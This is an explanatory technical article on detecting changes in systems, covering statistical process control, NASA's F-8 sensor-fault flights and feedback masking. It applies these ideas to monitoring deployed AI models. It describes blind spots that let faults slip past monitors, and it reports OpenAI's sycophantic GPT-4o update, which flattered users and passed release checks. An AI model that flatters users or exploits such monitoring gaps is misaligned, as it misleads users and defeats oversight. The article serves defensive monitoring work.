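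Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, twice with identical settings and no random sampling, and rounding errors flipped 1.3% of the results. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% flipped. The test correctly raised no alarm in any of these cases. It did raise one when they stored some of the model's intermediate results less precisely, which lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across 25,282 tasks. A simple rule that ignores drops of less than two points would have missed this. Another compressed version flipped 8.7% of the results with no net loss, so a high flip rate can be evidence that something has changed without being evidence that the model is worse.

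The accuracy of a compressed version of a larger model fell from 57% to 18%. The same weights did much better when run in other software, which suggested a bug in the serving program.

If an operator repeats such a test often, they can also drop the tasks that never flip in repeated runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues ran the small model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 tasks, and 5,604 tasks gave the same result every time. Removing those tasks almost halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in later comparisons with two compressed versions.

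These calculations are for a single comparison. If the operator repeats a 5% test every day, a healthy model will fail it about 18 times a year.

### Adding up the evidence

Bourazas explains in lecture slides on statistical process control that a monitor using only the latest result is fine for detecting large, abrupt shifts, but that accumulating evidence over time can reveal small, lasting shifts much faster.

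The standard way to accumulate evidence is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. It requires two descriptions of the residual, one for the healthy system and one for the changed system. For each new residual y, the user calculates how much more likely it is under the second description than under the first, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running sum:

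```
z(t) = ln [ p_changed(y(t)) / p_healthy(y(t)) ]
S(n) = z(1) + z(2) + ... + z(n)
```

The user concludes that the system has changed if S rises to an upper threshold, and that it is healthy if S falls to a lower one. If S is between the thresholds, the user takes another measurement. Wald's approximation sets the upper threshold at ln[(1 − β)/α] and the lower one at −ln[(1 − α)/β], where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and β is the accepted probability of a missed change. If α and β are both 1%, the thresholds are about 4.6 and −4.6.

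The calculation is simple when the noise follows a normal distribution. If the healthy residual averages zero, the changed residual averages μ, and both have standard deviation σ, then

```
z(t) = (μ/σ²) × (y(t) − μ/2)
```

A residual above half the expected shift counts as evidence of a change, and one below it as evidence of health.

When observations are independent and have the same distribution throughout, the test needs the fewest observations on average of all tests with the same limits on both error probabilities, whether or not the system has changed. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, call this optimality extraordinary. For a shift of one standard deviation and 1% error probabilities, the test needs about ten observations on average, while a test of fixed length needs 22.

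This test suits a system that is either faulty from the start of the test or healthy throughout. A deployed model may instead work well for months and then change, and by then the running sum of evidence would be very low. For a shift of one standard deviation, the sum falls by an average of 0.5 per observation while the system is healthy and rises by an average of 0.5 after the change. With one observation a day, the sum would need about 100 days after the change just to return to zero if the system had been healthy for 100 days.

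In 1954 E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which solves this problem by never letting the sum fall below zero:

```
S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t)),   starting from S(0) = 0
Raise an alarm when S(t) ≥ h
```

Suppose an operator gives a model about 525 new tasks each day. A healthy model solves 70% of them on average, and chance alone gives the daily score a standard deviation of two points. The operator wants to detect a fall of two points and sets h at 4. With y as the number of points below 70, the formula gives z = y/2 − 0.5. Ten days might look like this:

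| Day | Score | Points below 70 (y) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | −1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 68 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 67 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 68 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 1.0 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single score in the table would fail a daily test at the 1% level. Even the 66 on day 8 is only two standard deviations below normal. But the low scores add up, and the sum passes 4 on day 10. The last day the sum was zero gives a rough date for the change. Here it was day 4, so the operator would look first at whatever was released between day 4 and day 5.

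### Run length and optimality

The usual measure of such a monitor is its average run length, the average number of observations before it raises an alarm. It should be long before the system changes and short afterwards. By a standard approximation, the monitor in the example raises a false alarm about every 340 days and detects a two-point fall after about eight days. A daily test with the same rate of false alarms would raise an alarm only at scores of 64.5 or below, and would take about 25 days to detect the same fall. For a six-point fall, both methods take about two days.

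Raising the threshold h from 4 to 5 increases the time between false alarms from 340 to about 940 days, but it increases the detection delay only from about eight days to ten. The delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

With an average run length of 340 days, a healthy system has roughly a one in twelve chance of setting off an alarm in any given month, including the first. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) still uses the average run length as its criterion, though it cites a 2008 paper in which Mei questions whether that measure is always informative.

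In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a monitor by its worst average delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible series of healthy observations. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) states the problem as making this delay as short as possible while keeping the average run length to a false alarm above a chosen number. Lorden showed that CUSUM has close to the shortest possible delay when that number is very large. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, for shorter run lengths as well as long ones.

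These results require independent observations and exact knowledge of how the residual behaves before and after the change. Few operators know in advance how large a decline will be. The monitor above is optimal for a fall of two points and would take about 27 days to detect a fall of one point. The results also concern the average delay, so a particular change may take much longer to detect.

It is hard to know exactly how the healthy system behaves. Suppose the operator expects a healthy average score of 70, but the true average is 69. The time between false alarms then falls from 340 days to about 27, the same as the delay in detecting a real drop of one point. The two figures match because in both cases the scores average one point below the expected value. The operator cannot tell from the scores whether the model has declined or the expected value was wrong from the start.

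Collecting more data cannot by itself distinguish a real change from an error in the baseline. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but not the error, so the error becomes easier to mistake for a change. Engineers faced this problem when they put sequential tests on an aircraft.

### NASA's flight tests, 1979 to 1981

Voting requires at least three sensors of the same type, because a disagreement between two shows that one is wrong but not which. In 1975 the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory began studying for NASA whether an aircraft could manage with two. Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978), in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, proposed settling such a disagreement by using the physical relations between the suspect sensor's readings and those of the other instruments on board. They wrote that earlier methods of this kind needed far more computing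 than any foreseeable flight computer could provide.

NASA tried the idea in 13 flights of its F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire aircraft, a jet with computerised controls, between September 1979 and July 1981. The system monitored two instruments of each of ten types, taking a reading every 0.06 seconds, and ran alongside the normal flight software without controlling the aircraft (Deckert, 1983, *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*).

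The system detected faults only by comparing the two sensors in each pair. For each type of sensor, the engineers chose a design size, the smallest constant error they wanted to catch. The software averaged the difference between the two readings over a short window and reported a fault when the average exceeded three quarters of the design size. This threshold made the system equally likely to miss an error of the full design size and to report a fault for an error half that size. The engineers chose windows of two to ten readings to bring each probability close to one in 10,000.

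The software used the physical relations to isolate the faulty sensor only after the two sensors in a pair disagreed. The relations therefore had to stay accurate for only a few seconds, which kept the isolation tests reliable. For example, the software could compare the roll rate measured by a gyro with changes in the roll angle measured by another instrument. It ran a separate sequential test on each sensor in the pair and never assumed that one was faulty just because the other looked healthy.

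Deckert knew that the ordinary test would go wrong here. Even good sensors have small constant errors, and the aerodynamic equations are only approximate, so the residual of a healthy sensor could stay away from zero long enough to look like a fault. The solution was to subtract a worst-case error, E, from the evidence at each step. For a positive fault of size μ and with the same signs as above, this gives

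```
z(t) = (μ/σ²) × (y(t) − μ/2 − E(t))
```

The residual now counts as evidence of a fault only if it exceeds half the design fault by more than E, the most that known errors could explain. E changed continually during the flight. For a gyro, it allowed for a slight misalignment, whose effect grows when the aircraft turns quickly. For some accelerometers, it allowed for a gust of wind, with a larger allowance in turbulent air.

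For most sensors, the sum had to reach 9.2, which corresponds to a one in 10,000 probability of each kind of mistake. For the Mach meters, altimeters and attitude instruments, the software reset the sum to zero whenever the evidence favoured a healthy sensor, much as CUSUM does, because it could not tell when within the window the fault had begun. The threshold for those sensors was higher, at 11.4.

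In one trial, the worst-case term kept the software from flagging a healthy gyro as faulty. The engineers added an error to one pitch-rate gyro and simulated a misalignment in the other, which was otherwise healthy. As the aircraft rolled, the healthy gyro's residual drifted in the direction that would have suggested a fault, but it stayed smaller than the worst-case error, so its test never indicated a fault. The software isolated the faulty gyro 22 readings, or about 1.3 seconds, after the fault began.

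The pilot could insert such faults through the software during flight. Deckert gives average isolation times for a constant error 1.5 times the design size in steady flight at Mach 0.6. These are some of them:

| Sensor with the fault | Basis of comparison | Seconds to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Mach meter | Speed changes calculated from the accelerometers | 0.06 |
| Lateral accelerometer | Sideways force predicted from the airflow | 0.30 |
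| Roll-rate gyro | Changes in the aircraft's attitude | 0.48 |
| Pitch-rate gyro | Changes in the aircraft's attitude | 0.90 |
| Normal accelerometer | Changes in velocity through the air | 6.51 |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | Changes in velocity through the air | 7.26 |

The last two are slow because a small error in acceleration takes time to produce a difference in velocity larger than a gust could cause. In one flight, the software took nearly eight seconds to isolate a faulty longitudinal accelerometer because it was still allowing for wind shear. Its estimate of turbulence could have justified a smaller allowance. Assuming a larger worst-case error prevents wrong decisions, but it also means that real faults take longer to isolate.

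The system also encountered two real failures. When a vane that measured the angle of the airflow developed an electrical fault, the software isolated it 24 seconds before the regular flight software detected anything. Later, a computer failure sent every signal from the first set of sensors to its negative limit, and the software rejected them all within 1.3 seconds.

Deckert considered the results excellent but warned that about nine hours of flight were too few to measure the rates of false and missed alarms. A monitor that raises no false alarms in nine hours could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as one every three hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. The engineers had also inserted most of the faults in these tests themselves, always in the first sensor of a pair.

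### The two Mach meters

During the last three flights, the software isolated the inserted faults well, except that the software had trouble identifying a normal accelerometer that read too high when the aircraft was in a tight turn. After long analysis, the engineers concluded that the problem came from both Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound and were reading about 0.05 too low, rather than from the accelerometer test.

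The two Mach meters took their air pressure from the same openings in the aircraft, so they shared the error and their readings matched. The error was 0.05, exactly the size of fault the software was designed to detect in this instrument. If only one meter had been wrong, comparing the two could have revealed it. Instead, the software used their average to predict what the accelerometers should show. In a tight turn that prediction depends strongly on speed, so the Mach error made it hard for the software to isolate accelerometer faults. When the engineers removed the error from the recorded data and reran the analysis on the ground, the software isolated those faults without difficulty.

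Deckert and colleagues had foreseen faults that affect both sensors of a pair, such as those caused by heat. Their 1978 design also ran the physical tests at regular intervals, even when the sensors agreed. The version that flew ran them only after the sensors disagreed. Regular tests might not have helped anyway, because that version's test for the Mach meters compared only changes in speed, which a constant error does not affect.

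Deckert concluded that deciding whether a slow drift in a residual was a fault or a known error had mattered far more than using an optimal decision rule. The flights support this. A better rule for adding up the evidence would not have fixed the slow isolations, which came from assuming worst-case errors, or the failure in tight turns, which came from a wrong reading that the software treated as correct. Willsky, who had worked on the 1978 design, similarly advised dealing with model errors when generating the residual.

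The same applies to the audit of Claude Code. The fall in file reads per edit was too large to be noise, so an elaborate statistical test would have added little. It was unclear how much of the fall came from the user's switch to running many sessions at once. The worst-case error for a monitor of reads per edit would be the largest fall that such a switch could cause in a healthy agent. The user would have to measure it, just as the engineers had to learn from flight data how inaccurate the altimeters were.

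Deckert calls the analysis of the flight recordings painstaking and tedious, and says that a method requiring as much effort for each aircraft, or after each sensor replacement, would be impractical for a whole fleet.

### Why industry adopted so little

The F-8 tests were meant to lead to aircraft with fewer sensors, but largely did not. Zolghadri (2013), in *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems*, found that after forty years of research, the use of model-based methods on aircraft in service was still extremely limited. (FDIR stands for fault detection, identification and recovery.) One exception was the Airbus A380, which used analytical redundancy to detect one specific failure. Airlines and manufacturers still relied mainly on duplicate hardware, voting and fixed thresholds.

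A clearer success was a model-based monitoring method that Zolghadri, of the University of Bordeaux, developed with Airbus. It was certified for the Airbus A350, and *Signal and model-based fault detection for aircraft systems* dates its first commercial flight to January 15, 2015. So regulators will accept such a method for passenger aircraft. But in *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (2017), Zolghadri could still identify few real applications of these methods apart from the Kalman filter, which is standard in navigation.

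Zolghadri's main explanation is that the existing methods work. Manufacturers understand them well, and a replacement has to offer a clear gain to justify years of testing and a new certification. Many academic methods do well on average but badly in the rare and extreme conditions that matter most for an aircraft. They often lack clear instructions for choosing their settings, and a crude method that engineers can tune properly may work better than a sophisticated one they can't.

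There is also a gap between universities and manufacturers. On the nine-level scale that the industry uses to rate a technology's maturity, academic work usually ends at level 3, and manufacturers take over at level 6. Zolghadri calls the levels in between a "dead valley", where work is slow and produces few publications. The EU-funded ADDSAFE project brought Airbus together with universities and research centres from 2009 to 2012 to try to close this gap, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

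An example in the 2017 paper, on detecting runaways, shows how small the gain can be. In a runaway, a control surface such as an elevator moves without a command. Airbus already detects this by comparing the electric current sent to the actuator with the current expected from the surface's commanded and actual positions. Zolghadri tested a method that continually estimates how the surface responds to commands. It raised no false alarms on Airbus's test bench and was faster than the existing monitor in 11 of 16 test conditions, equally fast in four and slower in one. It used about 4.5 times as much computing, though only 0.1% of the processor's capacity. At the time of the paper, it had reached level 5.

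The existing monitor already compares a residual from a one-line model with a threshold, so the industry has rejected complicated models more than the idea of using residuals. CUSUM is also simple to calculate, and iTeh's *Control charts* describes an international standard for its industrial use.

Zolghadri sees models as a useful supplement to duplicate hardware in aerospace. Using a model to detect a runaway sooner, for instance, reduces the load on the aircraft, so designers can make its structure lighter. He considers it misleading to argue, as early papers often did, that models should replace the duplicate hardware.

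The slow adoption of these methods in aerospace is only weak evidence against using them on AI systems, because aircraft makers could instead install a third sensor, whose faults would usually be independent of those in the other two. Extra copies of a language model don't fail independently if they all receive the same edited prompt. Zolghadri's practical objections still apply, though. A monitor for a language model also needs settings that its users understand and must keep working under unusual conditions, such as a sudden rush of new users or the first day after a deliberate update.

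## Changes that leave no trace in the residual

A better threshold or a larger sample helps detect a change only if the change affects the residual. Some changes never do, and others affect it only briefly, even though the fault remains. For linear systems, control engineers know exactly when this happens, and Gustafsson's electric motor example shows why.

### Detectable and strongly detectable faults

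A fault is detectable if one can build a residual that reacts to it but not to the inputs or disturbances. It is strongly detectable if the residual also stays away from zero for as long as a constant fault lasts. Nyberg, in *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems*, calls a fault weakly detectable if it meets only the first condition. Many faults are constant once they appear, and if such a fault is only weakly detectable, it produces just a short pulse in the residual.

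To check a given residual, engineers write down its transfer function G(q), which shows how the fault reaches the residual. The symbol q means "one reading later". A constant looks the same one reading later, so setting q to 1 gives the final effect of a constant fault:

```
detectable:            G(q) is not zero for all q
strongly detectable:   G(1) is not zero
```

The motor's first residual, r1, is the angle reading minus the angle predicted from the previous readings and voltage. Suppose the shaft stands still at an angle of 10, and at the third reading the angle sensor begins to read one unit too high:

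| Reading | True angle | Sensor shows | Prediction | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

From the fourth reading on, the prediction starts from a wrong angle, so its error cancels the error in the reading. The residual r1 is the present offset minus the previous one, so G(q) = 1 − 1/q and G(1) = 0. The second residual does not use the angle. A controller that relies on this sensor will still stop the shaft one unit short of its target.

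An offset in the speed sensor is strongly detectable because it permanently shifts the two residuals to about −0.33 and 0.33. *Low-Complexity Monitoring of DC Motor Speed Sensor Additive Faults* reports experiments in which a Kalman filter detected such faults in a 200-watt motor running without a load at 80 to 690 revolutions per minute.

No threshold can make up for the missing signal from the angle sensor. After the jump, the faulty motor's residual is the same as a healthy motor's, noise included, so any threshold low enough to trigger an alarm would trigger it just as often for a healthy motor. A monitor can detect the fault only at the jump itself, so one switched on later cannot detect it. If noise gives r1 a standard deviation of 0.5, an alarm at 1.5 in either direction would catch the jump about 16% of the time. With readings 0.4 seconds apart, a healthy motor would set off the same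 alarm about every two and a half minutes.

Designing a different residual doesn't help either. Over two moments, the offset adds 1, 0, 1, 0 to the four readings of angle and speed. A healthy motor whose shaft started one unit further round would produce the same readings, because the equations depend on how the angle changes, not on the angle itself. The parity method must cancel the unknown starting state, so it also cancels the offset. A longer window only repeats the 1, 0 pattern. Nyberg's *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators* proves that if any linear residual can detect a fault, strongly or weakly, then one can do so by looking back no more steps than the system has state variables.

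Nyberg's result also settled a question that Chen had left open. Chen simulated an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving base, and applied the same fault to each of its three sensors. The residual followed the shape of the fault for two sensors, but soon returned to zero for the first. Nyberg showed that no linear design can strongly detect the fault in the first sensor, because the position it measures has no influence on the rest of the system, just like the motor's angle. The limit therefore lies in the pendulum and its sensors. Chen had attributed it to the residual's design, rejecting another explanation at the time, that the fault no longer affected the system.

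Chen gained more time to detect the offset by passing the residual through a slow filter, so that the pulse fades over minutes. With the filter Chen suggests, about 5% of the pulse remains after five minutes. After that, someone has to compare the sensor with an outside reference, such as a mark on the shaft at a known angle, to find the offset.

### A direction nobody measured

A change does not produce even a pulse if it affects only quantities that the monitor leaves out. This is the main reason why the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 got through OpenAI's checks, which covered a good deal:

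| Check before release | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use |

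None of these evaluations tracked sycophancy, and even the offline tests of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not yet include their work. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it.

Adding more problems to the same tests would not have helped. If flattery has no effect on a maths score, a test of that score with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time, whether it uses a hundred problems or a million. Testing the parts of the update separately did not help either, because the changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

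The expert testers' unease was the only correct warning, and OpenAI later said that going ahead despite it was the wrong decision, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms this kind of check produces.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence, even when the quantitative results are good. A later update could still change something else that nobody has thought to measure, and OpenAI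 accepts that its tests will not catch everything.

### Inputs that have not occurred

Even the right measurement reveals nothing until the system receives an input on which the change matters. Suppose the motor gets only 80% of the voltage that the controller commands. The two residuals are then

```
r1 = −0.2 × 0.0703 × voltage
r2 = −0.2 × 0.3297 × voltage
```

The residual r2 is about −0.066 at one unit of voltage, but both residuals are zero at zero voltage, so a motor at rest looks healthy however weak its supply has become. *A Setup for Active Fault Diagnosis* (Niemann, 2006) describes this as a general limit of passive methods, which cannot detect a fault until a command or a disturbance excites it.

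For a language model, the question is how often users send a request that the change affects. If a share p of requests is affected and the monitor examines n of them at random, it misses all the affected ones with probability

```
(1 − p)^n
```

If a change affects a fraction p of requests, a monitor has to sample about 3/p requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The bug that made Codex switch languages occurred in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a monitor would have to examine more than about 1,200 sessions, and someone would still have to recognise the odd answer as a fault. For a change that affects one request in a million, the monitor would have to sample about three million requests.

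Random sampling will eventually include a common situation, but a fixed list of test inputs may never include it. For example, no number of fresh sessions would have exposed Claude Code's caching bug. A fixed list may also never test an ability that no user has used yet.

### When the monitor shares the defect

Nyberg gives an example with two sensors in which every command and disturbance moves both readings equally, so the only residual unaffected by them is the difference between the readings. A constant fault initially affects the two sensors differently, but eventually it raises both readings by a third of its size. The difference then returns to zero, even though both readings are wrong. The F-8's Mach meters agreed in the same way because they drew air from the same openings.

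Engineers call a defect a common cause when it affects several parts that were supposed to check each other. Common causes limit what extra checks can achieve. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of changes. If their misses are independent, they will both miss only 1% of changes. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, they will both miss about 5.3%. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 5%, and adding more would not bring it below 5%.

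OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a new reward in training the GPT-4o update and as one of the measures in its user trial, so the training and the trial had a common cause of error. OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained partly on these ratings was therefore likely to do well in the trial, and the fault itself would have improved its score. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the incident, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, a weakness that a short trial would have shared.

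An automated grader can also introduce a common cause into a monitor. If an operator uses the same language model to answer questions and to mark the answers, an update that introduces a factual error may lead the model to give wrong answers and mark them correct. Using an older version as the grader would avoid this problem, but the two versions would still share any errors they both learned from the same data.

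In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asks who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, so an automatic plant needs automatic alarms. But people are no better at watching a silent alarm. One answer is to test the monitor with a version of the system that is known to be worse, much as the F-8's pilot inserted faults in flight. For GPT-4o, that would have meant running a deliberately flattering model through the release checks, and someone would have had to think of flattery as a possible fault beforehand.

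### A controller that hides the fault

Many machines use feedback to correct their own errors. A controller compares the output with a target and changes the command until the two match. For example, a heater might warm a water tank in a room at 20 degrees. When the system is healthy, each percentage point of heater command keeps the tank one degree warmer than the room, so a command of 40% holds it at 60 degrees.

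If the heater loses 20% of its power, the same command keeps the tank only 32 degrees above the room instead of 40. The controller therefore raises the command from 40% to 50%, a 25% increase, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. The temperature returns to its target, and anyone who watches only the thermometer will see no sign of the fault.

The fault is still visible to a monitor that uses both signals. It subtracts the rise it would expect from the command from the rise that the thermometer shows:

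| Condition | Command | Measured rise | Expected rise | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Heater weak, command held fixed | 40% | 32 | 40 | −8 |
| Heater weak, controller active | 50% | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Thermometer 5 degrees too high, controller active | 35% | 40 | 35 | +5 |

The weak heater produces a slightly larger residual with the controller active than without it. In the bottom row, the true rise is only 35 degrees because the controller has made the water too cold to keep a false reading on target.

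A disturbance can look like the weak heater. If the room cools to 10 degrees, the controller also has to send a command of 50% to hold the tank at 60. A monitor still set for a room at 20 degrees will calculate a residual of −10 and report a fault. Measuring the room temperature with a second thermometer makes it possible to tell the two cases apart.

The controller can hide the loss only while the heater has power in reserve. In this example, the reserve runs out when the heater has lost 60% of its power and the command reaches 100%. Any further loss makes the tank start cooling at once. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She therefore wants automatic systems to monitor their own variables for unusual movements and to fail obviously rather than decline gradually, which engineers often consider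 a virtue.

Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, show how feedback can mask a fault in a simulated hovercraft that had to pass through five points. They reduced the left motor's thrust by 20% and replayed the commands from a healthy run without feedback. The craft missed its course, and something was plainly wrong after the second point. When feedback was used, the craft reached the points despite the same fault. Such masking can waste fuel and delay the discovery of a worsening fault.

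*Joint Synthesis of Control and Fault Detection Algorithms* (Jacques, Hamelin and colleagues) describes a conflict between diagnosis, which needs to detect faults, and control, which should make the output insensitive to them. Its residual compares the measured output with an output simulated from the actual commands, as the tank monitor does. The controller's settings affect this residual only if the model is inexact. In simulated systems with one command, two outputs and a model up to 20% wrong, designs that gave more weight to diagnosis could detect smaller faults but controlled the system less well.

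Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *A class of observer-based fault diagnosis schemes under closed-loop control*, found that some existing fault diagnosis methods stop working when a common type of feedback controller is running. They redesigned the observers so that the methods worked again.

### An agent that retries until its tests pass

A programming agent that runs tests and tries again after each failure is also a feedback system. The test result plays the part of the temperature, and the number of attempts plays the part of the heater command. Suppose an attempt passes half the time when the agent is healthy, and the agent gives up after ten attempts. A change then reduces its success rate by 20%, from 50% to 40%:

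| | Healthy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt passes | 50% | 40% |
| Average attempts per task | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Tasks that pass within ten attempts | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Attempts rise by about 25%, just as the heater command did, while the share of finished tasks falls by half a percentage point. With 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, an operator would need about 1,700 tasks from each version to detect the change by counting finished tasks, but about 140 by counting attempts. These figures assume that attempts succeed independently. In practice, an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so the share of finished tasks would probably fall further.

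Users may notice only longer waits and higher bills. They can also create their own feedback loop by rephrasing a request until the answer is good enough. A survey of finished work would then show little change, but the number of messages per task would rise.

More attempts can also mean that users have brought harder tasks, as a cold room makes a heater work harder. The operator therefore needs a measure of difficulty independent of the agent, or a fixed set of tasks. A fall in attempts also deserves attention. If someone weakens the tests by mistake, wrong code passes sooner and the agent stops early, just as the controller with the faulty thermometer turned down the heat.

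### Sending a test signal

*Active Fault Diagnosis for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2018) names feedback controllers and uncertainty about the system as two of the main reasons ordinary operating data can fail to reveal a fault. In active diagnosis, engineers add a small test signal and look for its effect on the residual, rather than waiting for an input that reveals the fault.

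The motor with the weak supply has a residual of zero at rest, so the engineer applies a brief voltage of 0.1 to reveal the fault. With 20% of the voltage missing, r2 should be about −0.0066. If the noise in r2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 14 independent tests are enough to detect the fault at the error rates used above. Doubling the voltage reduces this to about four tests but moves the shaft twice as far.

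Niemann simulated two masses connected by springs, each with its own sensor, and fed a weak, slow wave into the controller throughout the run. One sensor lost a quarter of its sensitivity after 100 seconds, and the other did so after 200. Each fault soon produced a growing response in its own test result and did not affect the other's. The faults had their largest effect at a frequency of one radian per second, but a wave fifty times slower revealed them much sooner and disturbed the masses less. Niemann still warns that detection with such a simple signal can take a long time.

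Active diagnosis helps when a fault's effect depends on the input, as it does for a weak motor and for most changes in a language model. It cannot reveal the offset in the motor's angle sensor, because any test voltage moves the true angle and the reading by the same amount.

The equivalent for a deployed AI system is a probe, a fixed input sent to see whether the response has changed. To expose the caching bug with a probe, someone could start a session in Claude Code, have the agent make an edit, wait more than an hour, and then ask over several turns why it made the edit. Each run would take over an hour and use computing time. Probing an agent that edits files or sends messages also requires a safe copy of its environment, which may differ from the real one in the respect that matters.

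If the agent normally retries, the operator has to record the first attempt or switch retries off for the probe. Switching them off for real users would expose the fault just as well, but those users would receive the failures. The operator also has to choose the probes in advance. Niemann's signals are designed for specified faults, and a probe that tests whether the agent forgets things after a break will probably reveal little about whether it flatters users.

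### Baselines that absorb the change

Operators often let the baseline follow recent results, to keep up with users' changing habits. A common rule moves it a small part of the way towards each new score:

```
new baseline = old baseline + λ × (score − old baseline)
```

With λ at 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way toward the latest score each day. If a model's score suddenly drops by six points and stays there, the residual is six points on the first day, less than three a week later and about 0.6 after 22 days. The model is still as bad as it was on the first day, but the baseline has fallen almost as far as the score. The moving baseline has made the drop only weakly detectable, like the offset in the angle sensor, when a fixed baseline would have left it strongly detectable.

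A slow decline may not even produce a clear pulse. If the score falls by the same amount each day, the residual settles at that amount divided by λ. For a fall of 0.02 points a day, this is 0.2 points, a tenth of the daily noise in the earlier CUSUM example. After a year the model has lost 7.3 points, and the residual is still 0.2. A smaller λ makes the residual larger, but the monitor takes longer to adjust to harmless changes in use.

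The same thing can happen without a formula. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If a company compares each release only with the one before it and accepts a loss of up to one point each time, the score can fall by five points over five releases without any single loss exceeding the limit.

Some operators may prefer to stop updating the baseline whenever the monitor shows early signs of a change. This protects against a sudden drop but does little against a slow decline, in which those signs stay weak. It is safer to keep a frozen baseline alongside the moving one and measure it on fixed inputs, so that changes in users' habits cannot affect it. When a planned update makes the frozen baseline obsolete, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and record the difference before replacing the baseline. The sum of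 these differences shows how much the system has changed since the first release.

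## Testing whether the served model is still the same

Users can also compare a model that someone else runs with a frozen baseline on fixed inputs. A test of identity checks whether the model's output distribution, the probability it gives to every possible answer to every prompt, has changed at all. A test of behaviour checks whether one behaviour, such as rudeness or translation quality, has changed by more than the user will accept. If the provider moves the model to a different type of chip, a test of identity may correctly raise an alarm even though no user would notice the difference. A test of behaviour should not raise an alarm in that case, but someone first has to choose the behaviour, a way to score it and a tolerance. Both kinds of test depend on knowing how much an unchanged model varies.

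### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 1 the model picks tokens according to these probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score. The same request at temperature 0 should therefore always get the same answer, but on most services the answers sometimes vary.

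Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different answers at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences appeared later in the text.

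The cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A model's answer to one user depends slightly on how busy the server is, so in fault diagnosis terms, other users' traffic is a disturbance. The server processes many users' requests together, and the software changes the order in which it adds numbers to suit the size of the batch. People often blame the chip's many processors for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't matter in ordinary text generation, where the software adds numbers in the same order whenever it processes the same batch of requests.

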